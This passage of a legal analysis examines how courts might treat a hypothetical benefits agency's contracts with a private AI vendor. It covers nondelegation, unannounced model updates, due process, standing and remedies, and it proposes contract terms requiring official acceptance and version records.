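The vendor is clearly private under *Lebron*, so the agency's main argument would be that the vendor decides nothing. Judge McMahon's description of ChatGPT as the government's "chosen instrument" supports that argument, most strongly under the fixed contract, where the agency has chosen the version in use.

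### Subordination

*Consumers' Research* comes close to settling the case of the fixed contract in the agency's favor. The vendor's recommendations have no effect without the agency's consent, and the Supreme Court refused to consider how often an agency withholds it. A claimant could object that the company in that case made no policy, while the vendor's model does, but under this contract the agency has adopted the model's policy as its own.

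The outcome under the open contract depends heavily on where the claimant sues. A claimant would have a good chance in the Fifth Circuit, which held in *Black* that later review of a private body's enforcement decisions was not enough. In the D.C. Circuit, *Alpine* would help a claimant who had lost their only income.

The Sixth Circuit's approach is more favorable to the government, but its reasoning may not cover a benefits agency that has signed away control over updates to its system. The court upheld the horseracing penalties because the FTC could make rules that controlled every aspect of enforcement. The benefits agency lacks comparable control unless its regulations override the contract.

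In all three circuits, the government could also argue that deciding whether someone qualifies for a public payment is not coercion, unlike fining a horse trainer, and that the Supreme Court let private insurers make such decisions in *McClure*. A judge could find this convincing, although *McClure* was only a due process case.

The silent contract is the hardest of the three to judge. It passes on a formal reading because no denial takes effect without an official. But the Supreme Court's reasoning weighs against it, because the telephone company had to ask the FCC whenever a rule was unclear, while this vendor can settle an unclear point without telling anyone. A lower court would probably follow the formal rule and uphold the contract, though one judge on the panel might well dissent.

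If GSA's clause applies, the right to suspend the model at any time helps the agency, because courts gave the FTC credit for powers it had never used. But suspension is a blunt power, much like the "extreme remedy" that Judge Ho considered insufficient in *Rettig*.

### The update

Under the fixed contract, the agency adopts each version as it would adopt a named edition of a technical standard, which is about as legally safe as any option here.

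*Rettig* is the government's best case for the other two contracts, but federal actuaries in that case checked every premium before approving it. Nobody makes a comparable check under the open contract. Under the silent contract, an official looks at each file, but only for a few minutes and without knowing that the standard has changed.

The claimant's best argument may come from administrative law rather than the Constitution. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a stricter policy on swearing in broadcasts, but said that an agency changing its position must show that it knows it is doing so. An agency can't show that if it never heard about the vendor's update. *FAR from the APA*, a Center for Progressive Reform commentary, argues that if a model relied on a hidden factor that Congress did not intend the agency to consider, the agency has unknowingly relied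 on it too.

The government would reply that it has changed no policy, since the manual's wording is still "insufficient medical evidence", and that each denial rests on the reasons the official gave. That argument could save a denial with careful reasons specific to the case. It would be much less persuasive if the claimant could show that the agency approved nearly identical files a month earlier.

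The claimant has a weaker argument that the agency should have invited public comment on the update. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters relating to benefits from that requirement, so the claimant would need another statute or regulation that imposes it.

If the agency belonged to a state, the claimant could also rely on that state's constitution. A Pennsylvania court would start from *Protz* and a Texas court from Texas's eight-factor test. The open contract would do worst under both.

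### Due process

The procedure an agency owes a claimant depends partly on whether the claimant already receives the benefit. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later, reasoning that those benefits don't depend on financial need and that the decision usually rests on standard medical reports. First-time applicants have a weaker claim because the Supreme Court has never decided whether they have a property interest in the benefit, although several appeals courts have held that they do.

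Before George Eldridge's payments stopped, the agency sent him its tentative conclusion with reasons and invited him to respond. Under the open contract, a recipient might learn of the denial only when the money failed to arrive. That would be unlawful under *Goldberg* for a subsistence benefit, and probably under *Eldridge* for the other benefits. The agency could fix this by sending a proposed denial first and waiting for the recipient's response.

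The claimant may also be unable to find out why the model marked the claim. The rulings on Houston's teachers and West Virginia's home-care budgets come from trial courts, so they don't bind other courts, but both require that people get a real chance to check the result. The fixed contract makes this possible because the agency can run the same file through the same version again. Under the silent contract, the agency may not know which version it used. If its letter explains the manual's old standard but the model applied a new one, the letter is wrong, and a hearing officer who never learns of the change can't correct the error.

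After *McClure*, the vendor's being private adds little to any of this, since it charges a flat fee.

### Terms that would change the answers

The most important change to the open contract would be to require an official to approve each denial before it takes effect. That would make it similar to the silent contract, and the horseracing dispute would no longer matter to the case. If the agency can't do this for every claim, it could require approval where people would lose income they already receive.

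Turning the silent contract into the fixed one takes several terms, and leaving one out can defeat the rest:

- The vendor may not put a new version, threshold or instruction into service until an official accepts it in writing.
- The agency can run both versions on its own past claims, for long enough to read the files on which they differ.
- The vendor keeps the old version available until the time for appealing its decisions has run out.
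- The system records which version handled each claim.
- The agency may give test results and version records to claimants and courts.

Security repairs need an exception, but the vendor should have to show afterwards that the repair changed no recommendations.

OMB's memorandum M-25-22 already requires something like the second term, but it takes a different approach to the last. It prohibits contract terms that stop an agency from disclosing the vendor's testing "internally". Claimants are outside the agency, so a vendor could comply and still insist that the agency withhold the test results from people whose claims it denied.

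### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Someone whose benefits the agency denied will usually have it. A recipient who only fears that next year's model will be stricter probably won't, and neither will a citizen who merely dislikes private AI in government. An association can sue on behalf of members who have lost benefits.

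The claimant probably doesn't have to prove that the old version would have approved the claim. The Supreme Court said in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that people who challenge a decision under the separation of powers don't have to show what would have happened in a "counterfactual world". A claimant relying on *Fox* should still try to show that the update changed the outcome, because a judge could easily justify leaving the denial in place if it didn't.

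Benefits statutes usually require people to finish the agency's own appeals before they go to court. In *Eldridge*, the Supreme Court relaxed this requirement for a constitutional claim that was separate from entitlement, where later payment might not repair the harm. In *Carr v. Saul* (2021), the Court let Social Security claimants raise an Appointments Clause objection they had not raised at their agency hearings, partly because the hearing officers could not have fixed the problem. A hearing officer who must apply the vendor's model is in a similar position, though Congress can write a stricter rule for a particular programme.

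### The whole system or one denial

A facial challenge to the fixed contract would almost certainly fail, because most of its applications are lawful. A claimant could still bring an as-applied challenge by showing that the official approved a batch of denials without opening the files.

The open contract is a better target for a facial challenge because every denial takes effect in the same way. The Fifth Circuit would probably accept that reasoning, but the Sixth Circuit might hold that one properly reviewed denial is enough to defeat the challenge. Because this contract doesn't come from a statute, a judge can strike down the agency's practice without holding any act of Congress unconstitutional, which should make the ruling easier.

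Under the silent contract, the natural challenge would be a class action against a single update, brought for everyone it newly marked for denial. McMahon's reasons for allowing a class action over the humanities grants would help the challengers. Some of the 5,000 people may have had weak claims anyway, but that affects what each of them receives, not whether the agency noticed that its standard had changed.

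### What a claimant would need to find out

The most useful evidence would be the contract, the vendor's record of changes, and the record of which version handled the claim. The next most useful would be the thresholds and instructions, any comparison of the old and new versions, and data on how long officials spent on each file. The claimant may have none of this at the start.

The denial rate may be public, and it can be informative. The invented agency decides about 8,300 claims a month, so chance alone would rarely move a 12% denial rate by more than 0.7 percentage points. A sudden rise to 15% would be strong evidence that something had changed, but it would not show what had changed. The claimant would still have to rule out a change in the claims themselves.

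The Freedom of Information Act gives people access to federal records but exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly and let the government withhold each store's food stamp revenue. A vendor would argue that the exemption also covers its thresholds and test results.

The judge normally works from the record the agency compiles. Courts are reluctant to question officials about their thinking without strong signs of bad faith, so a claimant is better off asking what the official had on the screen and for how long. Challenging the record itself can also help. In the humanities grants case, the government's first record left out AI entirely.

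### What a court could order

The usual remedy is to set the denial aside and send the claim back. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing before a different judge because the agency's judge had not been properly appointed. By analogy, a claimant who won on delegation or authority should get a new decision from an official who reads the file and does not start from the model's answer.

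The government might resist even that by citing *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). In that case, the Supreme Court refused to treat an agency's past acts as void merely because Congress had protected its director too strongly from dismissal, and left the challengers to show that the protection had harmed them. But that director had been properly appointed and had authority to act. A vendor that nobody authorised to decide claims is in a weaker position, so the claimant would probably win this point under the open contract. The claimant would have a harder time under the silent contract, because an official with full authority signed every denial.

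A court could also bar the agency from using the new version until officials had tested and accepted it. After *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal judge generally can't extend an injunction to people who aren't part of the case, so claimants would want a class action. The Supreme Court left open whether a judge can still cancel an agency's policy for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

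Compensation is much harder to get. Claimants who win can receive the benefits they were owed, but the federal government is generally immune from damages for constitutional violations. In *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to let a prisoner sue a private company that ran a halfway house for the federal government for such damages. A federal benefits vendor would very likely have the same protection, unless it had broken some other law. People harmed by a state's vendor can at least try suing under Section 1983.

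The remedy would take less time if the agency had kept the old version. The agency could then run the year's denials through that version and find the 5,000 that the update had newly marked, and officials could read those files in 2,500 hours. If the vendor had deleted the old version, the agency could not tell which claimants the update had affected, and officials would need 7,500 hours to read all 15,000 files.
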